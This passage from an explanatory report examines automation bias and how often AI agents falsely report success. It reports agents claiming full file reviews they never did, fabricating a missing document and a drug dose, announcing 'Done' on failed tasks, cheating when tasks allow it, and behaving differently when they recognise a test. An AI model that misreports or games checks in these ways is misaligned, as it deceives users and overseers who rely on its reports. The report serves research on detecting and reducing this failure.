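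Skitka took this as evidence that people who obey a wrong instruction have mostly failed to look for other information. The recall test supports the slightly broader claim that contrary information doesn't enter their thinking, whether or not it reached their screen. But the scenarios removed much of the difficulty of real decisions by stating the reliabilities as percentages, and the readings in the life-support simulation unambiguously contradicted the wrong diagnosis. Zewe's evidence was less clear, because a known leak could explain the hot pipe he noticed. People may discount evidence more often when it has a plausible innocent explanation, which these experiments deliberately excluded.

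### What experiencing a failure changes

The 88 students in the second experiment of Manzey and colleagues also provide the clearest test of how earlier failures affect later checking. Half of them met a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. All of them then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. The number who accepted the final diagnosis in each group was as follows:

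| Correct diagnoses before the final one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20 percent of the students who had not experienced an earlier failure of the aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5 percent of those who had. The experimenters had warned everybody that the aid was imperfect, so the difference came from experiencing a failure. In the two groups that worked through 20 correct diagnoses, students who had experienced an earlier failure opened 97 percent of the necessary readings during that stretch, while the others opened 92 percent.

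In the same table, the contrast is weaker after 20 correct diagnoses (three against two) than after five (six against none). The protection may have faded, or the change may be due to chance, since the numbers are very small. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect from the length of the reliable run, and students with an early failure kept checking at a nearly constant rate. These findings suggest that the protection lasted for the session, but the session was only about two hours long, so they don't show how people behave after six months without a failure.

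One early failure sharply lowered the students' ratings of their trust in the aid, and the ratings then rose slowly as the aid made more correct diagnoses. The students did not check less as their trust recovered. Students who said they trusted the aid more still opened almost every reading they needed.

The researchers had also expected people to check less and less after repeated success, because each skipped check that caused no trouble would encourage them to skip another. The experiment gives little support for this. Among students who had seen no failure, those who had received 20 correct diagnoses accepted the wrong one less often than those who had received five, although the difference is too small to mean much. In the first experiment, only the checking of inessential readings declined. Checking may take longer than a few laboratory sessions to decline, or it may decline only when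 it is more tedious than a few clicks.

People seem to become more careful only about the kind of failure they have experienced. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, students who experienced missed alarms in training monitored the system more when there was no alarm, but did not check diagnoses more thoroughly. Bahner and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment in which the training failures were wrong diagnoses. Students who had experienced these checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. Taking extra care only with the function that failed is reasonable if the two functions fail independently, but risky if a single defect affects both or if the user has not yet experienced the other kind of failure. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function.

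### Other influences on checking

*Humans and Automation* lists several factors in how well people monitor automation: workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and the visibility of its state indicators. People also check less when checking takes more effort, even when the stakes stay the same. In the first experiment of Manzey and colleagues, students completed 98 percent of the necessary checks for the simplest faults, which required two readings, and 91 percent for the most complicated faults, which required them to try out control actions and watch the effects.

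That decline was greatest among students whose aid carried out the whole repair after they approved the diagnosis. They usually opened the readings but tended to skip the control actions. Of the three aids, this one is the most like an AI agent, because it did the work as well as describing it. Yet its users were no more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. Five of 14 did so, compared with six of 14 whose aid only named the fault and seven of 14 whose aid also listed the steps. The evidence is mixed, though, because some earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues review had found stronger bias with more extensive automation, including one in which pilots received advice on ice forming on their aircraft.

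Accountability has a similarly uncertain effect. Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this did not significantly change how they performed. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, whichever condition they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This second finding comes from a post hoc analysis. Feeling accountable may make pilots check, or conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check.

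Skitka tested several remedies with 144 students, who flew the flight simulation alone or in pairs. Some received the word "Verify" with every instruction from the automated aid, and others learned in training that they must verify each instruction. Neither measure significantly reduced errors, and neither did adding a second crew member who shared responsibility for watching the gauges. The only effective measure was to teach students what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. These students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed unannounced events just as often.

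The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic and concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with Skitka's result if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the best-informed students followed 43 percent of the automation's wrong instructions. It is harder to reconcile with the evidence that experiencing a failure helps, unless being told about failures has a different effect from experiencing one.

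The same review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and reported that simple practice does not overcome complacency. A trainee practising with a reliable aid may see hundreds of correct results and no failures. The students who most often avoided the last wrong diagnosis had already seen the aid get one wrong, though they had practised no longer than the others.

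## How often is an agent's report of success false?

In the laboratory experiments, the researchers chose how often the automation would be wrong. Nobody sets an AI agent's error rate, so researchers have to measure it. Their figures from 2025 and 2026 range from 3 percent to more than 90 percent. They vary partly because the agents and tasks differ, and partly because some figures are shares of all reports, some are shares of failed tasks only, and one is a share of users' complaints.

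The most useful figure for someone reading an agent's "Done" would be the share of success reports that are false. The main studies do not give this as their headline figure, but some publish enough data to calculate it.

### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told *Fortune* about a user who gave 80 files to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and asked it to check each one, flag problems and fix what it could. The agent reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11 of them (Nolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*). The story is second-hand and the user is unnamed, but researchers have since produced the same failure many times under controlled conditions.

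*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test made up of five tasks. In each, the agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. Two collections contain text, one with 519 planning documents from a software team and the other with 240 mathematical proofs to vet. The other three contain code, and the agent has to audit the security of a billing service (100 files), review a cloud infrastructure (100 files), or decide whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). Every collection was small enough for each model to read in full. The prompts put no pressure on the agent to lie and included an instruction to report how it had scoped its review.

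To find out what an agent had read, the researchers recorded the result of every tool it used. They counted a file as touched if the agent received at least one line that occurred in no other file in the collection. This standard is generous, since a keyword search that returns one such line from a long file is enough. Among the runs in which the agent touched every file, 17.8 percent covered less than half of the lines.

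An AI judge then compared the agent's final message and written brief with the list of touched files, and gave each run one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| All files touched | Saw at least one line from every file | 366 |
| Admission | Left files out and disclosed it | 152 |
| Omission | Left files out and did not mention it | 213 |
| Overclaim | Left files out and claimed a complete review | 409 |

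In 1,140 runs with 12 models, agents left at least one file untouched 774 times (67.9 percent). In 622 of these incomplete reviews (80.4 percent), the agent either denied the gap or did not mention it, and Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. Only the 409 denials, or overclaims, are strictly false completion reports, which is 52.8 percent of the incomplete reviews and 35.9 percent of all runs. An omission is closer to the unlit lamp at Three Mile Island, because the report contains no false statement about coverage and the reader draws the wrong conclusion from the missing information.

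The misleading share of incomplete reviews ranged from 59.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. The models also misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap in 25 of its incomplete reviews and denied it in the other 36. Grok-4.6 denied the gap only eight times but left it unmentioned 54 times.

To test whether the agents skipped only unimportant files, the researchers planted one to four serious defects in each collection, such as a fraud alarm that triggered no response. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8 percent, but they had warned their users. These figures pool five tasks of unequal difficulty, so the difference between 58.2 and 32.4 percent may partly reflect which tasks the agents skipped files in.

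When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to check, some runs approved it and restated the faulty step in its correct form. These runs also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. It was the only step without one. This resembles the "looking-but-not-seeing" of some students in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment.

OverclaimBench probably overstates how often agents skip work in general. The researchers used large collections and scattered the evidence across files, partly because agents did not reliably skip work on simpler collections. They also tested the tasks mainly on Claude Opus while developing them, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

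### Reports from real programming sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined everyday work instead, using SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents on public software projects. They sampled 435 work reports, at most one per session, and compared each report's claims with the record of what the agent had done. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24 percent), and three or more in 57 of those.

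The 37 percent figure counts every report with at least one unfaithful claim, however minor, so it is not the share of agents that falsely reported finishing a task. An agent that miscounted a to-do list would count the same as one that announced a repair that did not work. The researchers counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went further than the record could support, so some unfaithful claims may have been true by luck.

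A separate collection gives a better idea of what goes wrong. It contains 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Yang and colleagues sorted them into four categories, with some claims in more than one:

- **Overstated task success** (235 claims, 69.3 percent). The agent claimed to have achieved more than it had, often after making a real edit or passing a real test.
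- **Misreported observations** (45 claims, 13.3 percent). The agent was wrong about what it had done or seen. One reported 14 pending to-do items when the folder held ten.
- **Faulty technical explanations** (42 claims, 12.4 percent). The agent presented a guess about a cause as established, or stated a technical rule that was wrong.
- **Misattributed evidence** (28 claims, 8.3 percent). The agent credited a real result to the wrong file, feature or version.

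In one case of overstated success, a user asked an agent to clear the conflicts in an outside contributor's pull request, which was linked to the contributor's own copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had uploaded the work to the main project instead of the contributor's copy, an error the tests could not have detected. The user asked why the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another upload, which also had no effect, before it discovered that it was using the wrong destination. It then sent the work to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the pull request had updated.

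Another agent uploaded a repair to a website and then reported that the site was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had tested the previous version, which was still running. Like the lamp at Three Mile Island, the check accurately showed something other than what the reader needed to know.

After a user challenged a claim, resolving the problem took an average of 4.29 more messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, because a few very long cases raised the averages. The recorded time includes the agent's responses and tool use but not the time users spent reading and typing. The figures also exclude the harm from false reports that nobody challenged.

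### Errors that users complained about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 programming sessions for episodes in which a user corrected the agent or objected to something it had done, and found 16,118. In 22.58 percent of these, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. That is about 3,640 episodes, or one for every five or six sessions. The real number is probably higher, because users do not object to misreports they never notice and may fix others without comment.

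Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of these episodes per user message fell, while the share that involved misreporting rose. These trends do not show whether misreporting itself became more common. The rise in its share was also not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analyzed code-editor agents and command-line agents separately. Misreporting made up 26.66 percent of complaints about command-line agents and 20.36 percent of complaints about code-editor agents, and command-line agents accounted for more of the later sessions. Part of this rise may therefore come from a change in the tools people used.

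The two studies of real sessions overlap, so they do not independently confirm each other. Tang and colleagues included SWE-chat in their data, and Yang and colleagues took their disputed claims from Tang and colleagues' annotations.

### Failed tasks that agents reported as successes

Another approach is to start with failed tasks and look at how the agent described them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) did this with tau2-bench, a customer service simulation in which a program checks the company's database at the end of each conversation. An agent may, for example, tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the database contains none. Of 1,730 failed conversations, 616 (35.6 percent) ended with such a false report of success. In another 753 the agent acknowledged that it could not finish or handed the customer over, and the remaining 361 were unclear. Advani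 sorted the closing messages automatically by phrases such as "successfully" and "has been", and human readers agreed with the sorting in 91.5 percent of a sample of 200.

The agents falsely reported success in 45 percent of failed airline tasks and 47 percent of failed retail tasks, but only 3 percent of failed telecom tasks. In the telecom simulation, the customer could independently check whether the agent's action had worked, which may have discouraged false reports. However, the 3 percent represents only 15 cases, and the telecom tasks differed in other ways. The rate also varied by model, with GPT-5.2 reporting 13 percent of its failures as successes and Qwen3-Max-Thinking reporting 79 percent.

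On AppWorld, where agents carry out errands in simulated shopping, music and payment apps, agents reported success in 75.8 percent of 1,879 failed runs. They recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody had to interpret their prose. The agents used older models such as GPT-4o, and Advani left out 3,120 runs that stopped without recording either word. He also left out two agent designs whose "success" was in effect a command indication, because they recorded it whenever they reached their last step, regardless of the outcome.

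*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as agents that write programs to move a simulated two-armed robot. Each agent made three attempts at each of 25 tasks. It was supposed to end each attempt by declaring success or failure, and a hidden program then checked the positions of the objects. GPT-6 Astra failed 20 of its 75 attempts and claimed success in 3 of those 20 (15 percent). The researchers ran Claude Opus 5 with two different sets of supporting software. It claimed success in 13 of 38 failed attempts (34 percent) with one set and 11 of 41 (27 percent) with the other.

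In many failed attempts, the agent reached its limit on time or actions before reporting whether it had succeeded. Excluding these attempts, Claude Opus 5 wrongly claimed success in about half of its failures (13 of 27 and 11 of 23), and GPT-6 Astra did so in 3 of 17.

### Agents with broken tools

The highest rates come from tasks that the agent could not complete as the user had asked. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, wrote 200 such tasks and gave them to agents based on 11 models. In some, the file-reading tool did not work; in others, the file did not contain the answer, or the agent had to download a document that did not exist. An honest agent would report the problem. The title refers to employees who hide failures from their superiors, but the researchers' definition covers any report that suggests more success than the record shows, whether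 or not the agent intended to deceive.

When the file-reading tool was broken, the agents gave an answer without mentioning the problem in 62.5 percent of tasks on average. The rate was 27.5 percent for GPT-4.1 and 97.5 percent for Kimi-k2. In one log, an agent looking for a drug's dose recorded "Dose found: None" and then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. When the agents had to download a document that did not exist, they failed to report this in 61 percent of tasks. In 45 percent, they wrote one themselves and saved it under the requested name. The researchers did not count such a file as a fabrication if the agent gave any hint that it was synthetic.

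These percentages show what agents did once something had gone wrong. They contain no information about how often tools break in ordinary use.

### The share of success reports that are false

The user with "Done" on the screen does not know whether the task has failed. The chance that the report is false depends on how often the agent fails as well as on how it reports its failures. Let *f* be the share of tasks that fail and *s* the share of failures that the agent reports as successes. If the agent also reports every real success, the share of its success reports that are false is

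*f* × *s* / (1 − *f* + *f* × *s*).

In the retail part of tau2-bench, 22 percent of tasks failed, and the agents reported 47 percent of those as successes. The share of success reports that were false is therefore 0.104 / (0.778 + 0.104), or about 12 percent. In the table, the figures for Advani's data come from this formula, and those for the other two studies come from counted claims.

| Test | Failures reported as successes | Success reports that were false |
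|---|---|---|
| Advani, telecom | 3% | 0.4% |
| Lyu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 15% | 5% |
| Advani, airline | 45% | 11% |
| Advani, retail | 47% | 12% |
| Lyu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 27% and 34% | 27% |
| Smyth and colleagues, all models | 53% | at least 53% |

For OverclaimBench, "failure" means an incomplete review and "success report" means a claim to have covered every file. The last figure is a minimum because 409 of these claims were false and at most 366 could have been true. Advani's figures leave out the unclear messages, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

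An agent can have a lower figure than another in one column and a higher figure in the other. Claude Opus 5 reported a smaller share of its failures as successes than the airline and retail agents did, but its success reports were false more than twice as often because it failed about half of its attempts at the robot tasks. An agent's success reports can therefore become more reliable just because the agent gets better at the work. Guo and colleagues' results are not in the table because no agent could really succeed at their tasks, so every claim of success was false by design.

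### What developers report about newer models

Most of these studies tested models that newer versions have since replaced, but developers also publish some measurements of their own. According to Digital Applied (2026), a business blog, the June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from Anthropic (2026) includes a test of whether a model honestly summarises a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

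In OverclaimBench, however, Claude Fable 5 claimed a complete review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs, or 73.6 percent. The difference may be due to how visible the failure was. A failed test leaves an error message in the record that the model is summarising, whereas an unopened file leaves nothing, so the agent has to keep track of what it has not done. If that is right, a low rate on Anthropic's test suggests that the agent accurately reports failures it has seen, but is only weak evidence that it reports work it has skipped.

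*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions, which found that Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Newer versions have not always been more honest. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes it as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models communicate more clearly than earlier ones, though clearer communication is not necessarily more accurate. Anthropic's user guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, still includes advice for when the model stops before the work is done.

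peralice (2026), an early outside tester, tentatively concludes in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that the model overclaims about as much as Claude Opus 5.5, although it cheats less. This conclusion is based on a few days' work. On tasks that the model could pass by cheating, it cheated in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. When peralice skimmed the runs that the grading program had flagged, they looked so honest that the grader seemed to be at fault. In fact, the model had misreported the numbers used in its code, and the difference mattered.

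Measurements of the newest models are also weakened by the models' frequent ability to recognise a test. In one of peralice's tasks, adding a sentence that identified it as part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 percent to 7 percent. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43 percent of Anthropic's own audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice the model made. The system card gives little indication of how this changed the results. Logs of ordinary use are less affected, which is a reason to give studies like Yang and colleagues' more weight than their small samples would otherwise justify.

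OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour, in a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This category is much broader than false reports, so the figure does not show whether false reports also halved.

### Why agents report success they have not achieved

A false completion report usually combines unfinished work with a misleading account of it, and the two may have different causes. To separate them, Smyth and colleagues had six models repeat the reviews in a further experiment, either alone or with subagents (helper agents that take over parts of a task). With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of these that agents reported misleadingly rose from 81 to 94 percent. Misleading reports still fell from 46 to about 31 percent of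 all runs, so users would have been better off with subagents.

The explanations for unfinished work are mostly expert opinion. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders had taught models to give long answers, and that developers then pushed models to be concise to save money. If they push too far, he said, models start to do less than users asked. Yoshua Bengio made a similar point about training that discourages heavy use of computing power.

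There is more evidence on the misleading accounts, and most of it concerns training. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers refine it by rewarding outputs that people or programs rate highly. A grader who sees only the final message may reward a convincing claim of success as much as actual success, and an honest admission of failure less. Training would then teach the model to make such claims.

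Smyth and colleagues consider a second possibility, in which no grader ever rewards a false report. If the training tasks are easy enough, the model always does the work it reports, so training cannot distinguish a model that aims to finish from one that aims to report finishing. The difference would appear only when a user sets a long, tedious task. Their experiment does not show which account is right.

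Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 always disclosed the problem when the file it had to download did not exist, but it failed to do so in 72.5 percent of tasks when the download tool was missing. In OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports on 93.6 percent of the reviews they left incomplete. Training evidently can change how a model reports failure, but the improvement may not extend far beyond situations like those in the training.

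Advani asked five AI models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. None scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three of the judges rated conversations with confident closing language as more complete, whatever the outcome. Using such judges to assign rewards would train agents to write confidently. Tang and colleagues suspect something similar, since coding errors fell as a share of complaints while misreporting rose, and working code is easier to reward than honest reporting. Many other things changed over the same months, so the shift in complaints is weaker evidence.

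In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the wording of a request also affected how often agents left failures unreported. Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which leaves no obvious place to report that a file would not open. Without this requirement, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent for one DeepSeek model, from 87.5 to 52.5 percent for GLM-4.5, and from 95 to 72.5 percent for Kimi-k2. Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem also lowered the three models' rates, from between 64 and 83 percent to between 25 and 50 percent. The agents could therefore recognise and report many of the failures they would otherwise have omitted. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents may treat an error message as a minor obstacle because it reaches them as one more line of text with no instruction to stop.

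Greater ability alone does not seem to solve the problem. Smyth and colleagues found that, within the Claude and GPT families, when models left a review incomplete, the more capable ones were about as likely to mislead as the weaker ones. The highest rate of false success in Advani's customer-service data came from Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In those cases, it used its reasoning to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

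## Do confident explanations make people check less?

Researchers long hoped that explanations would help people catch an AI's wrong answers, because readers could reject an answer if the reasons for it made no sense. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this idea with an AI that was about as accurate as the people it advised. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and screening left about 100 for each version of each task. The workers decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. All of them saw the AI's answer and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words in the review or, for the law school questions, an argument of up to two sentences.

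When people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence figure, they judged 89 percent of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84 percent for the AI alone and 82 percent for people alone. Adding explanations did not improve on this. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The law school questions showed the same pattern. One of the researchers had written the arguments for right and wrong answers in the same tone, so people could not use the tone to tell which answers were right.

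The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, explaining its answer raised participants' accuracy by about 5 percent. Most people could see the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI less once they had seen it make obvious errors.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

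Results like these led some researchers to conclude that explanations would not reduce overreliance unless the system also forced people to think first. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed instead that people weigh the effort each option takes against its benefits, perhaps without being aware of it. Doing a task alone or checking the AI's answer takes effort, while accepting the answer takes almost none but risks a mistake. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

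A useful explanation lowers *c*, the effort of checking, in the earlier rule that checking is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the explanations Bansal's team used did not lower it enough. Judging a review is easy without help, and following an argument about a law school question may take about as much work as answering it. This would explain why the explanations did not help, but not why they did harm. To do harm, an explanation must also make the answer seem more likely to be right, which lowers the reader's estimate of *p*, the chance that it is wrong.

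Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people to test their account. Participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. In some versions, it also showed its route. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

Highlighting the route on the maze reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares), where finding the way out unaided is slow, but made no clear difference in small (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) ones. When given no explanation, people accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones, as one would expect if they were saving effort.

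In the second experiment, some people saw the route in words, such as "left, up, right, up", beside the maze. They accepted more wrong answers than people with a highlighted route, and about as many as people with no explanation. The small, exploratory third experiment made the errors obvious by turning the line blue where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

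The last two experiments tested whether people respond to rewards. In one, people solving large mazes accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the other, people could earn 100 credits using only the AI's answer, or give up some of those credits to see an explanation too. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for a written one, so they seem to have recognised that the highlighted route saved them more work.

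A completion summary is most like the written route. It lists steps in words, and the reader must compare them with the work, which is usually in another window. In the discount-code example, "I updated the date check and ran the full test suite" does not make the failed test easier to find. A link to the test results would be closer to the highlighted route. The blue line has no obvious equivalent, because the researchers knew where each error was, whereas an agent that could locate its own error would be unlikely to report success.

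The arguments for law school answers increased overreliance, but the written routes did not. The routes may have had so little effect because a list of directions is tedious to follow and gives no reason to believe that it leads to the exit. Completion summaries contain both lists of steps and reasons to believe that the steps worked. Unlike most real work, the mazes also had low stakes, and every wrong route contained a visible error.

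### A bare answer compared with an explained one

Modern language models explain their answers by default. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of these explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 participants eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants had help from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong on half of the questions. Theta's answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

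| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so people agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong. The useful comparisons are therefore within each column. Adding only an explanation raised agreement by 11 percentage points when the answer was right and by about five when it was wrong.

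Participants could also write a follow-up question for Theta, although they never saw a reply. They did so 65.3 percent of the time when Theta gave a wrong answer in one sentence, but 27.6 percent of the time when it explained the wrong answer. A one-sentence answer leaves more to ask about, so some of the additional questions may have come from curiosity instead of doubt. Even so, the explanations made people much more satisfied with wrong answers.

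### Length and detail

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a language model's answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were right on 50 to 63 percent of the questions, and people who read their ordinary explanations tended to overestimate that accuracy. In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to write explanations of three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but the answers were no more accurate.

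Many of these questions came from professional or academic fields that most participants did not know. This put them in a similar position to the shop owner who cannot read code and has little to judge an agent's work by except how the summary reads.

Longer texts usually also contain more detail. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied detail directly by changing the number of facts, statistics and citations in an AI's response. Their 304 participants rated how strongly they believed a statement before and after reading the response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also changed how strongly people held their beliefs, but were less effective at making them change sides.

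Details in a completion summary can be accurate without supporting its main claim. The agent in the discount-code example could truthfully have named the file it edited and quoted the new date check. Those details would have made its summary more convincing, but the main claim would still have been false.

### Sources and contradictions

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources had a better effect than explanations. When answers came with links but no explanation, people agreed with right answers more often and wrong answers less often than when they had neither. This happened even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Another 45 opened at least one link for every answer that had them.

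Opening a source roughly doubled the average time per question, from 1.08 to 2.11 minutes. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had links but didn't open them. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so some of the people who opened one and still answered incorrectly may have read the wrong part of the page or, like the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiments, looked at the evidence without taking it in.

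Explanations may also have discouraged people from opening the sources. When Theta was wrong, people opened a source 27.9 percent of the time without an explanation and 22.1 percent of the time with one. But the effect was only marginally significant across right and wrong answers combined, so the experiment provides stronger evidence that explanations increase agreement than that they reduce checking.

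A contradiction in an explanation can alert readers to a wrong answer without their opening anything. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when it did not. The contradictions arose by chance in three particular questions, so differences between the questions may account for part of this gap.

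### A friendly chatbot

Participants in the Theta experiment could check only by opening the links they were given. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 people use any website they liked and recorded the pages they visited with a browser extension. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Some had a neutral chatbot, while others had a warm one that began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The researchers rewrote the neutral answers to produce the warm ones, so that only the style would differ.

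The researchers estimated that warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a chatbot's wrong answer. The estimated effect on right answers was almost as large but fell just short of statistical significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether or not it is right.

Whether people checked depended mostly on the person, and warmth had no significant effect. Eighty-two people visited at least one web page other than an AI tool for every one of the six questions, while 63 never did for any question. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit these pages.

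Visiting ordinary web pages did not predict more accurate answers either. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict and had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so checking was unlikely to expose the errors. A user who checks an agent's claim against a misleading source would also be unlikely to catch an error.

### Confident wording and planted errors

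Agreement only indirectly shows how carefully someone has read. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured careful reading more directly by planting errors in an AI's reasoning and asking people whether they saw any. Each of the 800 participants read one item, made up of a picture, a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Because they read only one, participants couldn't learn from earlier items what sort of error to expect.

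The researchers started with sound reasoning, left some of it intact, and introduced one of three kinds of error into the rest. An omission removed a step the conclusion needed, a contradiction made the reasoning conflict with itself, and an invention added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. Separately, they varied the tone. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", confident versions used phrases such as "without doubt", and neutral versions kept the original wording.

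Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Then, on a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
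| Invention | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The 15.5 percent for sound reasoning is the false alarm rate, which suggests that some of the correct detections were lucky guesses. If 15.5 percent of people would have reported an error whatever they read, only about 28 percent really noticed the omissions, compared with roughly 60 percent for the other errors.

People who missed an error rated the reasoning about as highly as reasoning without errors, averaging 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust. People who reported an error averaged 3.30 and 1.99. Someone who dislikes a verdict may look harder for a flaw, so these ratings don't show that agreeing with a verdict makes people read less carefully.

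Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. They reported one for 40.5 percent of confident items, compared with 47.0 percent of neutral and 50.4 percent of hedged ones. Agreement and trust hardly changed, and average trust was 2.70 for both confident and neutral wording. A survey of trust alone would therefore have missed the effect.

These rates average about 46 percent, but people reported errors in about 58 percent of the flawed items, so the rates seem to include the items with sound reasoning. Confident wording may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as some correct detections. Park and colleagues report that its effect was greatest for omissions, which suggests that it did make people miss some real errors.

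Agents seldom write "without doubt" in completion summaries. They are more likely to write "All tests pass", which expresses neither explicit confidence nor uncertainty. Park's team did not test such flat statements separately, so the confident-tone effect may be a different size for them.

### Why omissions matter for completion summaries
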